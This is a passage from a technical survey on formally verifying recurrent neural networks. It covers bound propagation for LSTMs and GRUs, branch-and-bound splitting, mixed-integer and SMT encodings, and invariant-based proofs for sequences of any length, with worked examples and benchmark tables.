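The true threshold lies between the largest change the proofs covered and the smallest change the attack needed. On longer sequences, the proofs covered smaller changes but the attack needed larger ones, so the decline in what could be proved probably comes mostly from looser bounds and not from weaker networks.

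Ryou and colleagues also found that, when only one slice may change, they could prove less for early slices than for late ones with every method they tried. They explain that the approximation error from the first slice passes through all later steps, while the error from the last slice affects only the final step.

This casts doubt on a popular use of such bounds. Ko and colleagues treated a small certified ε as a sign that the classifier is sensitive to that part of the input. In a task that sorts questions by the kind of answer they need, the words with the smallest ε included "name" and "mountain", which seems plausible. When an LSTM processed the pen strokes of a digit, points near the start had a smaller ε than points near the end. Ko and colleagues took this to mean that early points have more influence on the digit's shape, but looser bounds for early steps would produce the same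 pattern. Attacking each position separately would help to distinguish the two explanations.

### Choosing better planes

POPQORN finds the planes for each product by gradient descent, which is slow because it improves a guess through many small adjustments. With 16 graphics processors, Ko and colleagues needed about four hours for 1,000 images split into four time steps, and a day for 14 time steps. Their formulas cover GRUs, but their experiments used only simple recurrent networks and LSTMs.

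*Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) instead uses zonotopes, which keep track of how later quantities depend on the input. A zonotope writes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared error terms, each between −1 and 1. Quantities that share an error term vary together. Cert-RNN bounds tanh between two parallel lines that are as close together as possible. For an input y between −1 and 1, the lines are 0.76y + 0.08 and 0.76y − 0.08, so the result is written as 0.76y plus 0.08 times a new error term. Cert-RNN bounds the products between two planes, which it chooses by case analysis.

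Parallel lines overshoot tanh at the ends of the interval. At y = 1, the upper line reaches 0.84, while tanh is only 0.76. RNN-Guard keeps an ordinary interval alongside the zonotope and uses the tighter of the two limits. In Zhang and colleagues' test on film reviews, this raised the certified share from 6.8% to 14.8% for an LSTM with 32 units, in the same running time. For a GRU of the same size, the share rose only from 17.4% to 17.8%. They attribute the difference to the LSTM's larger number of non-linear operations.

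Prover computes its planes by linear programming, which finds the best solution to a problem with a linear target and linear conditions. It works in three stages:

1. Pick sample points in the range of x and y. Find the plane that lies on the correct side of the surface at all of them and is as close to it as possible in total.
2. Find the point where the plane crosses the surface by the most, and shift the plane by that amount.
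3. Build several such planes from different parts of the range, and mix them in the proportions that best serve the claim.

The second stage is needed for soundness. If the first stage sampled σ(x)·tanh(y) only at the four corners of the ranges above, it could return the upper plane 0.08x + 0.446y + 0.065. Near x = 1.9 and y = 0.87, this plane lies about 0.005 below the surface, so it is not a valid upper bound. Raising the constant to 0.07 gives almost exactly the plane used earlier.

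Prover finds the size of the shift exactly, without further sampling. The difference between surface and plane is smallest at a corner, at a flat point along an edge or at a flat point inside the range. If the plane has slopes A and B, the inside points satisfy

σ(x)(1 − σ(x))·tanh(y) = A and σ(x)(1 − tanh²(y)) = B

Eliminating tanh(y) leaves an equation of degree four in σ(x), which has at most four solutions, so only a few points need checking. For σ(x)·y, no interior points need checking because the surface is a saddle.

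The third stage chooses planes to tighten the final bound for the whole network. The closest plane for each product is not always the best one for this, because the bound depends on how the errors combine. Prover cuts the rectangle of possible x and y along its diagonals into four triangles and computes an extra plane from samples in each triangle. Every plane must still be valid on the whole rectangle, so any weighted average of them is valid too. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to raise the lower limit on the difference between the scores.

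Ryou and colleagues illustrate this with a single LSTM step whose input lies between −1.2 and 1.2, where the goal is to prove that one hidden value always exceeds another. The proof needs a lower limit above zero for the difference between the two values. The closest planes give −0.11, which is too low, while the adjusted mixture gives 0.01, which is enough. The real minimum is about 0.10.

Mixing helped more in networks with more layers. On MNIST with ε = 0.01 and images in four slices, the certified share rose from 89% to 91% with one LSTM layer, from 73% to 92% with two and from 65% to 95% with three. Ryou and colleagues suspect that more layers help because they give the search more weights to adjust. With seven slices and one layer, the share rose from 56% to 63%.

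Prover is also faster than POPQORN. For a change in the first of seven slices, it took 65 seconds per image with single planes and 348 with mixtures, while POPQORN took 2,160. Prover also proved larger values of ε in this test. The largest network it was tested on was an LSTM with four layers of 256 units that recognised movements from motion sensors.

### Volume and tilt

DeepPrism, the verifier that Lin and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2026, scores planes by the volume and surface area of the solid between them. The volume is the area of the rectangle of possible x and y values times the distance between the planes at the rectangle's centre. The surface area, a second term in the target, is smaller when the planes are flatter.

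Earlier methods also chose planes by volume or an equivalent measure. The total gap that Prover estimates from samples differs from the volume between the planes only by an amount that does not depend on the choice of planes. *LinSyn* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) used volume to choose planes for arbitrary activation functions. DeepPrism solves for both planes in one linear program, but its objective does not link them, so two separate programs would give the same result.

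The penalty on tilt is therefore the new part. It helps, probably because back-substitution multiplies the looseness of earlier bounds by the slopes of later planes. A flatter plane captures less of the dependence on y but passes on less of the error in y.

The paper describes the penalty in two ways, so anyone reimplementing the method should check it against the released code. The introduction uses the distance from the upper plane's highest point to the lower plane's lowest. The formula adds up how far each corner of a plane lies above or below its centre. The published weights are 0.674 for the height and 0.326 for the penalty, and lower scores are better. With the formula, the tilted upper plane in the example above scores 0.69 and a flat plane at 0.67 scores 0.45, so the method selects the flat plane, which is just the interval. With the introduction's version, the tilted plane scores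 0.32 and the flat plane 0.67, so the method selects the tilted plane.

### How DeepPrism compares

Lin and colleagues tested LSTMs on MNIST with ε = 0.012, using 100 random test images for each network. They skipped images that the network misclassified and counted any proof that took over 120 seconds as a failure. All three verifiers used one upper and one lower plane, or their equivalent. The table gives the certified accuracy, the share of images classified correctly and proved robust:

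| Frames | Units | Layers | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 40% | 45% | 83% |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 25% | 49% | 68% |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 20% | 25% | 59% |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 53% | 81% | 88% |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 62% | 86% | 93% |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 7% | 14% | 53% |

DeepPrism certified the most images in every row and took 11% to 22% longer than Prover. Its proofs got harder with more frames or layers and easier with more units. Its lead over Prover was 38 percentage points in the first row but only 7 with 64 or 128 units. Prover certified 45% of images in the first row, less than its 49% with two layers, even though a second layer made single-plane proofs clearly harder in Ryou and colleagues' own tests. The 45% may therefore partly reflect one particular network.

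On speech and text the lead is smaller:

| Data | Perturbation | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spoken commands | −100 dB | 20% | 44% | 46% |
| spoken commands | −90 dB | 0% | 14% | 14% |
| spoken digits | −90 dB | 27% | 86% | 88% |
| spoken digits | −80 dB | 0% | 70% | 72% |
| film reviews | 0.05 | 51% | 77% | 84% |
| film reviews | 0.07 | 39% | 48% | 59% |
| film reviews | 0.11 | 11% | 11% | 16% |

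If these tests also used 100 samples, a lead of two points is a difference of two recordings. The RNN-Guard results need particular caution because the figures at the five smallest perturbations (51, 39, 27, 11 and 0) are identical for the spoken digits and the film reviews, which looks like a copying error.

Prover and DeepPrism give nearly the same results once both mix several planes. Lin and colleagues call the effect of the plane chosen "not significant" in that case, because gradient descent reaches similar results from either starting point. For the LSTM with two layers, mixing mattered more than the shape of the planes. DeepPrism certified 68% of images with single planes at ε = 0.012, but 93% at the larger ε of 0.014 when it divided each rectangle into four smaller ones and mixed their planes. With 16 rectangles it reached 96%, in about twice the time. For the LSTM with one layer,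 the finer division raised the share at 0.014 only from 70% to 72%.

Crude planes are enough to prove easy claims. Paulsen and Wang tested a standard LSTM on film reviews and let only the first word change. LinSyn certified about 90% of the reviews. POPQORN certified 93%, as did AutoLiRPA, a general tool that bounds the sigmoid, the tanh and the multiplication one at a time. Better planes matter most when a large perturbation or a long sequence brings the bounds close to failing.

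Figures from different papers are hard to compare, partly because the set of allowed changes varies. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network robust to changes in all frames at once is also robust to changes in any single frame, but the reverse need not hold. The networks differ as well. In Lin and colleagues' tests, Prover certified 77% of film reviews at ε = 0.05, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' tests, RNN-Guard certified less than 1% at ε = 0.03 for an ordinary LSTM.

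### When the answer is "unknown"

If the lower limit on the score difference is negative, the answer is "unknown", and an attack shows how many of these answers might be false alarms. Zhang and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with 32 units on film reviews and allowed every word's vector to change by up to 0.03 in each coordinate. They then counted the reviews that RNN-Guard could certify and those that survived a strong attack:

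| Network and training | Certified | Survived the attack |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, ordinary | 0.41% | 44.70% |
| LSTM, certified | 65.29% | 67.61% |
| GRU, ordinary | 0.00% | 47.18% |
| GRU, certified | 64.58% | 67.14% |

For the ordinary LSTM, about 44% of all reviews withstood the attack but still have the answer "unknown". A better attack might find violations in some of them, so the true share of robust reviews lies anywhere between 0.41% and 44.70%.

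Certified training nearly closes this gap by changing the network. Each training step computes the bounds and penalises the worst score they allow, so the network learns weights that keep the bounds tight. The LSTM's accuracy on unchanged reviews fell only from 75.2% to 73.9%, but one pass through the training data took almost an hour instead of nine seconds. The method also doesn't help someone who has to verify an existing network without retraining it.

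To find where the bounds for an existing network become loose, one can run it on a few thousand randomly changed copies of the input and record the lowest and highest pre-activation of every gate at every step. The true ranges contain these observed ranges and, apart from rounding errors, lie within the verifier's ranges. If the observed ranges and the verifier's nearly agree at the first step but differ tenfold at the last, the bounds have loosened along the way. Once the verifier's range for a forget gate's pre-activation is as wide as −5 to 5, the bounds allow the gate any value from 0.007 to 0.993 and no longer distinguish a cell that keeps its value from one that erases it.

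Mixing more planes is then the remedy that takes the least computation, followed by splitting the range into cases. If neither works, a binary search can find the largest ε for which the proof succeeds. That value is a valid guarantee for the recording, although the network may well tolerate a much larger one.

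## When the bounds are too loose: splitting cases and exact solving

When bound propagation returns "unknown" and an attack finds no violation, a verifier can split the problem into cases and bound each one separately. In the one-unit LSTM, splitting the range of the input error d in two was enough. Splitting every input range is impractical for real inputs. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so splitting each pixel's range once gives 2⁷⁸⁴ cases. Verifiers for recurrent networks therefore usually split the range of a value inside the network, such as the pre-activation of one unit at one step.

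### One cut by hand

Hosseini and colleagues describe a small network without gates that shows what a cut achieves. At each step it reads two new numbers, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, and computes

- a = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- zₜ = ReLU(a − b + zₜ₋₁), with z₀ = 0

Since a never exceeds b, z stays at 0. Suppose we want to prove that z is at most 2 after a given number of steps. Separate intervals for a and b allow a to be 1 while b is 0, so the upper bound on z grows by 1 per step and the proof fails at step 3.

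Linear bounds are tighter. The pre-activation x₂ − x₁ lies between −1 and 1, so a is at most 0.5(x₂ − x₁) + 0.5, and a − b is at most 0.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which is never above 0.5. The bound on z now grows by 0.5 per step and reaches 2.5 at step 5, where the answer becomes "unknown".

We now split the range of x₂ − x₁ at zero, at the first step only. In the upper half, a equals x₂ − x₁, so a − b is −2x₁. In the lower half, a is 0, so a − b is −(x₁ + x₂). Neither can be positive, so z is exactly 0 after the first step in both halves. The bound at step 5 then drops to 2, which is low enough to prove the claim in both halves.

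Longer sequences need more cuts. Each cut removes 0.5 from the final bound, but the verifier has to make it in every case that the earlier cuts created:

| Steps | Bound on z without cuts | Cuts needed | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 6 | 64 |
| 24 | 12 | 20 | 1,048,576 |

This procedure is called branch and bound. It is sound because every run of the network belongs to at least one case, and the verifier accepts the claim only if all cases pass. In the worst case, each split doubles the number of cases, but a case that has already passed needs no further splits. For ReLU networks the method can also be complete, because splitting on every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative leaves only linear cases.

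### Why early cuts help most

A loose bound at the first step affects every later step. In an example from Lin and Hong, a ReLU at step 1 has a pre-activation between −0.04 and 0.09, and the upper line exceeds the true ReLU by up to 0.028. If each later step multiplied that error by 1.5, it would reach 0.14 after four more steps. Cutting the range at zero removes the error at step 1. It also narrows the ranges at later steps, so some of them may no longer cross zero and need no cut.

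In the example, the bounds put the correct class's score at 0.18 or more and the best rival's at 0.21 or less, so the rival could score higher and the proof fails. After the split, the correct class's lower bound and the rival's upper bound are 0.23 and 0.19 in one half, and 0.27 and 0.17 in the other. The proof now succeeds in both halves, so the verifier doesn't need to split a ReLU at step 2 whose input could be positive or negative. To get the full benefit of a split, the verifier must recompute the ranges at all later steps in both halves, so the earliest splits take the longest to check.

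### Cutting inside an LSTM

Splitting a ReLU's input range at zero leaves no gap between its upper and lower bounds, because the function is exactly linear on either side. The functions in an LSTM stay curved wherever their ranges are split, so each split only narrows the gap. Products are the hardest to tighten this way. If a forget gate lies between 0.2 and 0.8 and the old cell value between −1 and 3, the best planes above and below their product are 1.2 apart at the centre, which is half the product of the two ranges' widths. Splitting the cell value's range in the middle reduces this to 0.6 in each half. Reducing it below a tenth of its original size takes four rounds of halving, which produces 16 cases.

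Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, extended branch and bound to such functions. Their method, GenBaB, is part of α,β-CROWN, one of the verifiers in the annual competition. It keeps a pool of unproved cases. In each round it takes a case from the pool, splits one range in two, computes bounds for each half, discards any half it has proved and puts the rest back. The claim is proved when the pool is empty. If time runs out first, the answer is still "unknown".

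Only some inputs lead to each half, and the bounds should make use of that. Let m be the difference between the scores, v the value whose range was cut and p the cut point. In the half where v is at least p, any number β ≥ 0 satisfies

m ≥ m − β(v − p)

A lower bound on the right-hand side over all inputs is therefore valid for this half. The verifier searches for the β that gives the highest lower bound. For the other half, it uses p − v instead.

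GenBaB chooses the cut point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines in the two halves. When a value feeds several functions, GenBaB adds up the areas for all of them. An LSTM's cell value, for example, enters both a tanh and the next step's product with the forget gate. Finding the best point from scratch for every cut would be slow, so GenBaB computes the best points in advance for a grid of ranges between −5 and 5 and looks them up later. This advance computation took 761 seconds for an LSTM and needs to run only once per network.

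Choosing which value to cut is harder, because a network has thousands of candidates and recomputing the final bound for each would take too long. GenBaB estimates the result with a shortcut. During the first pass, it stores linear bounds that express every candidate directly in terms of the input. To assess a cut, it recomputes only the planes immediately after the candidate, then inserts the stored bounds and jumps straight to the input. On a feed-forward sigmoid network, this choice mattered far more than the cut point:

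| Method | Images proved robust, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| no cuts | 28 |
| cuts chosen by an older rule, in the middle of the range | 34 |
| cuts chosen by the shortcut, in the middle | 57 |
| cuts chosen by the shortcut, at the precomputed points | 58 |

### Modest gains on LSTMs

Shi and colleagues also tested three LSTMs, allowing 300 seconds per image. One was the seven-slice MNIST network for which Prover had certified 63% of images. The other two classified small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, and were tested only on the harder ones that basic linear bounds could not certify.

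| Network | Prover | α,β-CROWN without cuts | With GenBaB's cuts | Survived an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 steps, 32 units | 63 | 82 | 84 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 steps, 32 units | 8 | 16 | 20 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 steps, 64 units | 3 | 9 | 14 | 100 |

On MNIST, better planes allowed 19 more images to be verified, while the cuts added only two. The α,β-CROWN verifier bounds each multiplication by a mixture of two equally close planes and adjusts the mixture to suit the final claim, much as Prover does with its planes. Adjusting the planes is therefore worth trying before any cuts when an LSTM claim remains unproved.

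Cuts helped other networks much more. They raised the number of images proved for a vision transformer (an image classifier without recurrence) from 1 to 49, and cutting only its ReLUs gave 47. The feed-forward sigmoid network's score doubled even though it has no ReLUs, so curved functions alone don't explain the LSTMs' small gains. Two other causes seem likely. The gaps for products shrink slowly, and GenBaB saves time by leaving the ranges of all other values unchanged after a cut. In a recurrent network, this loses part of the advantage of cutting early.

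### Ranking the units

Lin and Hong do recompute the later steps, which makes each cut slower and a good choice of cuts more important. Their method works as follows:

1. Compute the bounds without cuts, and stop if they prove the claim.
2. Give each hidden unit at each step an attribution score, which estimates how much it contributes to the correct class's score. They use SHAP, a common technique for dividing a model's output among the values that produced it.
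3. Keep the units whose pre-activation range crosses zero, and of these the five with the largest scores.
4. Cut them one at a time, earliest step first, and recompute all later ranges in each half.

Five levels of cuts allow at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 cuts, which is also the limit they set.

For each of 50 inputs, they raised the permitted change ε in steps of 0.001 until the proof without cuts failed, then checked whether adding the cuts made it succeed at that ε. A success therefore shows only that the cuts extended the guarantee by at least 0.001.

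Most of their experiments used simple networks. With 16 units and eight steps, the cuts rescued 24 of 43 failed proofs for ReLU and 35 of 50 for tanh. With 64 units and 32 steps, they rescued 12 of 50 and 4 of 50. They also tried small LSTMs on MNIST, choosing the cut point by the same area rule as GenBaB:

| Steps | 4 units | 8 units | 16 units | 32 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 of 44 | 22 of 40 | 23 of 27 | 14 of 16 |
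| 2 | 19 of 50 | 38 of 49 | 32 of 43 | 23 of 34 |
| 4 | 24 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| 7 | 11 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

For the LSTMs with 16 and 32 units, the rescued share falls steadily, from over 80% at one step to 16% at seven. Each extra step adds gates and products, while the number of cuts stays the same. Some of the failures may also be real violations; Lin and Hong do not report how many inputs an attack could succeed on.

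The third step of the method fits LSTMs badly because it gives special treatment to zero, where a ReLU changes slope abruptly but a sigmoid does not. If a forget gate's pre-activation ranges from 0.5 to 6, the gate can take any value from 0.62 to 0.998, which makes a large difference to memory. Yet the method never considers splitting this range, because it does not contain zero. Such gates are probably common, since training usually starts with a positive forget-gate bias.

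### Turning the network into constraints

Exact solving hands the whole question to a general-purpose solver. For a ReLU network, the usual form is a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let v be a pre-activation between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. Four conditions and one variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, describe y = ReLU(v) exactly:

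- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ v
- y ≤ u·δ
- y ≤ v − l·(1 − δ)

If δ is 1, the conditions force y to equal v, and if δ is 0, they force y to be 0. The solver first lets δ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. If that is too loose to settle the question, it tries δ = 0 and δ = 1 separately. This is the same cut at zero as before, but here mature software makes the cut and also solves each case exactly.

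Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, were the first to apply this to an agent with a recurrent network. They unrolled the network into an ordinary feed-forward one by copying its recurrent step once per time step. The layers of the unrolled network have to pass each input along until the step that uses it. Akintunde and colleagues compared passing along the raw inputs with multiplying all inputs by their weights at the start and passing along the results. Their agent had 16 ReLU units but only two inputs per step, a pendulum's angle and angular velocity, so passing along the raw inputs required fewer variables. At eight steps, the program had 4,970 variables with raw inputs and 11,130 with weighted ones.

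The solver can prove a claim or find a specific run that violates it. One claim was that after three steps, the pendulum would be no more than π/70 (about 0.045) to the left of vertical. The solver found a run in which the pendulum starts upright and at rest, the agent pushes left three times, and the pendulum ends at 0.046, just over the limit.

In a closed loop, unrolling repeats a lot of work. The action at each step depends on all observations so far, so Akintunde and colleagues add a separate unrolled network for each step. Eight steps need networks of length one to eight, with 36 copies of the recurrent step in total. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) avoids this by making the hidden state a variable, so each new step adds a single copy that takes the previous hidden state as input.

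Hosseini and colleagues later added bound propagation to this step-by-step encoding. If the bounds show that a pre-activation can't be negative, or can't be positive, its δ is already known and drops out of the program. In the small network above, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so b needs no δ. They compared the three approaches on the lunar lander's tilt limit of π/30. The agent has two recurrent layers of 32 ReLU units, and each check had 10,000 seconds:

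| Step | Unrolling | Step-by-step encoding | Step-by-step with bound propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 414 s | 26 s | 0.2 s |
| 5 | 8,649 s | 78 s | 50 s |
| 8 | time ran out | 336 s | 193 s |
| 10 | time ran out | 1,392 s | 396 s |

Keeping the hidden state as a variable brought the larger gain, a factor of 111 at step 5. Hosseini and colleagues say bound propagation made later steps faster by about another order of magnitude, but at step 10 the gain is a factor of 3.5 for the π/30 tilt limit and about 4 for the two wider limits. The 0.2 seconds at step 3 should also be treated with some caution. Bound propagation alone proved the π/30 limit there, and any bounds that prove that limit also prove the wider ones, yet the paper reports that the wider limits used exact solving and took about 14 seconds each.

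### Star sets

Star sets offer another exact treatment of ReLU networks, by following the set of reachable states forward instead of writing down constraints for a solver. A star set contains all points of the form

c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₘvₘ

where c is a centre, the v's are fixed vectors, and the coefficients α satisfy a list of linear inequalities. A zonotope is the special case in which each coefficient simply lies between −1 and 1. Multiplying by a weight matrix and adding a constant changes only c and the v's, so this part of a step is exact. When a ReLU's pre-activation crosses zero, the set splits in two, and each part gains one inequality.

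In the small network above, the possible inputs at one step form a square, and the ReLU in *a* splits it along the diagonal into two triangles. After ten steps there are 1,024 star sets, although *z* is 0 in all of them. To avoid this growth, a verifier can keep a single set per ReLU and add a new coefficient that lies between the ReLU's lower and upper lines. The method is then still sound but no longer exact, and errors build up over time as in bound propagation.

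Shi and colleagues cite work by Tran and colleagues (2023) that applies star sets to recurrent networks. For an LSTM, a star set cannot represent the result exactly, because sigmoid, tanh and the multiplication of two uncertain quantities all turn straight edges into curves. It can only enclose the result, using lines and planes like those of the previous section.

### Sigmoid, tanh and products

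Mixed-integer linear programs have the same difficulty. Hosseini and colleagues write that their framework can accommodate LSTMs, but it requires piecewise-linear functions, and all their experiments used ReLU agents. One can replace the sigmoid with straight segments of width 1, which gives an error of at most 0.012, and halving the width divides the error by four. The proof is sound only if the constraints allow for this error.

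The program also becomes much larger. Over four steps, a simple ReLU network with 32 units has 128 ReLUs, each with two pieces. An LSTM of the same size has 640 sigmoids and tanhs, each with perhaps ten pieces, and 384 products. A product can be rewritten using squares,

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

but that adds another 768 curves to approximate.

An alternative is to use a solver that works with the curved functions directly. SMT solvers search for values that satisfy a logical combination of conditions. Most of them support only piecewise-linear functions, as *Functional verification of cyber-physical systems containing machine-learnt components* notes, but the solver iSAT also handles products and exponentials. *Verification of LSTM Neural Networks with Non-linear Activation Functions* (Moradkhani, Fibich and Fränzle, 2023) uses iSAT to verify safety properties of LSTMs.

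The verifier gives iSAT the network's equations together with the opposite of the claim. iSAT keeps an interval for every variable and uses each equation to narrow the intervals, in whichever direction helps. In the one-unit LSTM, where the input error d lies between −1 and 1, the claim was that the new cell value stays below 2.5. Reasoning of this kind proves it as follows:

1. Assume that the cell value is at least 2.5. The old value contributes 1.905, so the input gate times the candidate must be at least 0.595.
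2. The candidate is at most 0.964, so the input gate must be at least 0.617.
3. The gate is σ(−d), so d must be at most −0.477.
4. The candidate is tanh(1 + d), so it is now at most 0.480. The gate is at most 0.731, which makes their product at most 0.351.
5. This contradicts step 1, so no violation exists.

Forward intervals alone stopped at 2.61, so proving the same limit required a cut. Here, assuming that the limit is violated narrows d without a cut.

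When narrowing stalls, iSAT splits an interval and explores one part. If it finds a contradiction there, it undoes the split and everything it deduced from it, then tries an unexplored part. If every part leads to a contradiction, no violation exists, as *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT* (2022) explains for feed-forward networks. Such a solver has to stop splitting at some minimum width, so it may instead end with a tiny box that it can neither rule out nor confirm as a violation.

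Each deduction still uses one equation at a time, so the intervals don't capture how distant quantities depend on each other. The solver has to compensate with cuts, and an LSTM with 32 units over seven steps has 896 gate and candidate pre-activations that it could cut, besides the cell values. *Verification of Neural Networks Containing Non-Linear Activation Functions* (Moradkhani, 2024), a thesis on the same approach, still lists size among the main obstacles for solvers. Interval solving is therefore most promising for a small LSTM and a short horizon.

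## Proving a property for sequences of any length

Bound propagation and exact solving both work through a sequence step by step, so their proofs cover only a fixed number of steps. A proof for every length needs an invariant, a set of states that contains the initial state and that no step can leave. If every state in the set satisfies the property, so does every state the network can reach.

The one-unit LSTM from the first section is a simple case. With its gates and candidate held at their original values, each step multiplies the cell value by 0.953 and adds 0.381. The claim was that the cell value stays below 9. It starts at 2, and if the old value is below 9, the new one is below 0.953 × 9 + 0.381 = 8.958, so by induction the claim holds for sequences of any length.

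### A limit on the cell state

In a working network the gates vary, but bounded inputs limit how far. Suppose that no allowed input can push a unit's forget pre-activation above z. The gate is then at most F = σ(z), which is below 1. The input gate times the candidate always lies between −1 and 1, so

|cₜ| ≤ F·|cₜ₋₁| + 1

If the old value is at most 1/(1 − F) in size, the new one is at most F/(1 − F) + 1, which equals 1/(1 − F) again. A cell that starts at 0 can therefore never exceed

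1/(1 − σ(z)) = 1 + eᶻ

*Stable Recurrent Models* (Miller and Hardt, 2018) proves this limit for LSTMs with any number of units. To find a valid z, one multiplies the absolute value of each of the unit's input weights by the largest allowed input, then sums these products and the absolute values of the unit's recurrent weights and constant. The recurrent weights have no multiplier because every hidden value lies between −1 and 1.

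Stopping the same calculation after t steps gives a limit of (1 − Fᵗ)/(1 − F) for that step:

| z | Limit at every length | Limit after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 149 | 73 |
| 10 | 22,027 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 485 million | 100 |

The limit is useful for a leaky cell with z = 2. At z = 10, the limit after 100 steps is barely below the 100 that holds for any LSTM starting from zero. The counting unit described earlier has z = 20, and its gate rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the argument no longer applies to the network as computed.

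The limit is also loose for a cell that holds a small value by closing its input gate. The calculation assumes that the input gate can be fully open at every step, so it gives this cell the same limit as a cell that counts. A better invariant would have to record which gate values can occur together.

Terzi, Bonassi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, replace the 1 in the calculation with I·G, where I is the largest possible input gate and G the largest possible candidate. They trained a seven-unit LSTM to model a chemical reactor. Its values were F = 0.82, I = 0.51 and G = 0.93, so the replacement lowers the limit on the cell from 5.6 to 2.6. This barely changes the limit on the hidden state, since tanh(2.6) is already 0.99. A finite range for the cell is mainly useful as a starting point for other proofs. A GRU needs no such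 calculation, because its state always stays between −1 and 1.

### Letting the limit grow with time

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, let the limit on the memory depend on the step number. This turns a question about a whole sequence into a question about a single step. Their example is a network with one ReLU unit,

sₜ = ReLU(xₜ + sₜ₋₁), with s₀ = 0

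Every input lies between −3 and 3, and the claim is that s stays below 16 for five steps. The proof goes as follows:

1. Guess that before step t the memory is at most 3(t − 1).
2. Check the guess. It holds at the first step, where the memory and the limit are both 0. Then assume that it holds before step t, and ask a solver for feed-forward networks whether the new value can exceed 3t. It can't, because 3 + 3(t − 1) = 3t.
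3. Replace the memory by an ordinary input m, and add t as another input between 1 and 5. Ask the same solver whether ReLU(x + m) can reach 16 while m is at most 3(t − 1). The largest possible value is 3 + 12 = 15, so the claim is true.

Both queries use one copy of the network, whereas unrolling would need five. The last query may let m take values that the real memory never reaches, so a violation found there can be spurious.

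A computer can search for the slope, which is 3 in this example. If the slope is too small, the second step fails, and if it is too large, the third step fails, so a binary search can find a suitable value. With several units, the slopes depend on each other. In another example from Jacoby and colleagues, the limit 8(t − 1) for one unit relies on a second unit staying at 0. If the second unit's limit rises to 2(t − 1), the first unit can reach 10t − 7 after step t, which exceeds its limit of 8t from step 4 on. They therefore choose all the slopes of a layer together, with a mixed-integer linear program.

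The method was tested on six ReLU networks that recognise which of 20 people is speaking. Each network had about 220 units, with at most eight memory units in a recurrent layer. Each claim to be proved was that changing every input number by up to 0.01 cannot make the runner-up overtake the top-scoring speaker after a given number of steps, from 2 to 20. The method proved 1,919 of 2,850 claims (67%), with a median time of 5.4 seconds, and left the other 931 undecided. On a smaller network, it answered a query covering 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling method of Akintunde and colleagues timed out after 24 hours.

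These were easy versions of the task because the unperturbed input was the same vector at every step, unlike real speech, and the claim left out the other 18 speakers. The method also proved fewer claims for longer sequences, because the limits kept growing while the real values mostly did not.

This approach makes it practical to verify long sequences, but only up to a chosen number of steps. A limit that grows without bound cannot prove that a value stays below 16 forever, and in the example above the claim is false at step 6. Jacoby and colleagues left LSTMs and GRUs for later work. A growing limit would suit an LSTM cell that counts, and a constant one would suit a leaky cell. The solver would then have to handle the gates' curved activation functions and products, which are also the main obstacle to exact solving.

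### Searching for invariants and loops

Hosseini and colleagues search for invariants without fixing their shape in advance. The search runs in two directions at once, over states that include both the environment and the network's memory.

The minimal search starts from the allowed starting states and keeps adding every state that one more step can reach. If a step adds nothing new, the collected states form an invariant. In the small ReLU network of the previous section, z starts at 0 and is exactly 0 after one step, so the search ends immediately and proves that z is at most 2 for sequences of any length. Proving the same claim for 24 steps by cutting took about a million cases.

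The maximal search starts from the set of all conceivable states and repeatedly applies the network's update step to the whole set. If every remaining state satisfies the property, only the first few steps from the actual initial state still need to be checked.

A leaky unit shows why both directions are useful. Each step replaces its state s with 0.5s + u, where u can be anywhere between −1 and 1. From s = 0, the reachable range grows to ±1, ±1.5, ±1.75 and so on. It approaches ±2 but never stops growing, so the minimal search never ends. If the maximal search starts from ±10, its range shrinks to ±6, ±4 and then ±3, which proves that s eventually stays within ±3.5. For an LSTM, the limit 1 + eᶻ could provide the finite starting range that the maximal search needs.

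Hosseini and colleagues refute "eventually" claims by finding a loop, as described earlier, and call a run that loops before reaching the goal a lasso. Their three techniques complement each other:

| Technique | "always φ" | "eventually φ" | "ψ until φ" |
|---|---|---|---|
| follow all runs for k steps | can refute | can prove | can prove or refute |
| lasso search | no use | can refute | can refute |
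| invariant | can prove | can refute, by proving "never φ" | can refute, by proving "never φ" |

Any of these methods may end without an answer, because the problem is undecidable. Bound propagation is precise enough to prove an invariant, since an invariant may include states that no run reaches. Establishing a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier state, requires exact solving because the network must actually reach every state in it.

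The lasso search as published can report loops that don't exist. It compares the set of states that runs can reach at one step with the set they can reach at an earlier step, and reports a loop if the two sets share a state. But the shared state may come from two different runs. For example, suppose a counter starts at 0 or 1 and goes up by 1 at each step, with the goal of reaching 10. The value 1 is possible both at the start and after one step, yet no run repeats a value and every run reaches the goal. To avoid reporting false loops, the solver must also require that a single run visits the state twice, which is easy to add because the program has variables for every step.

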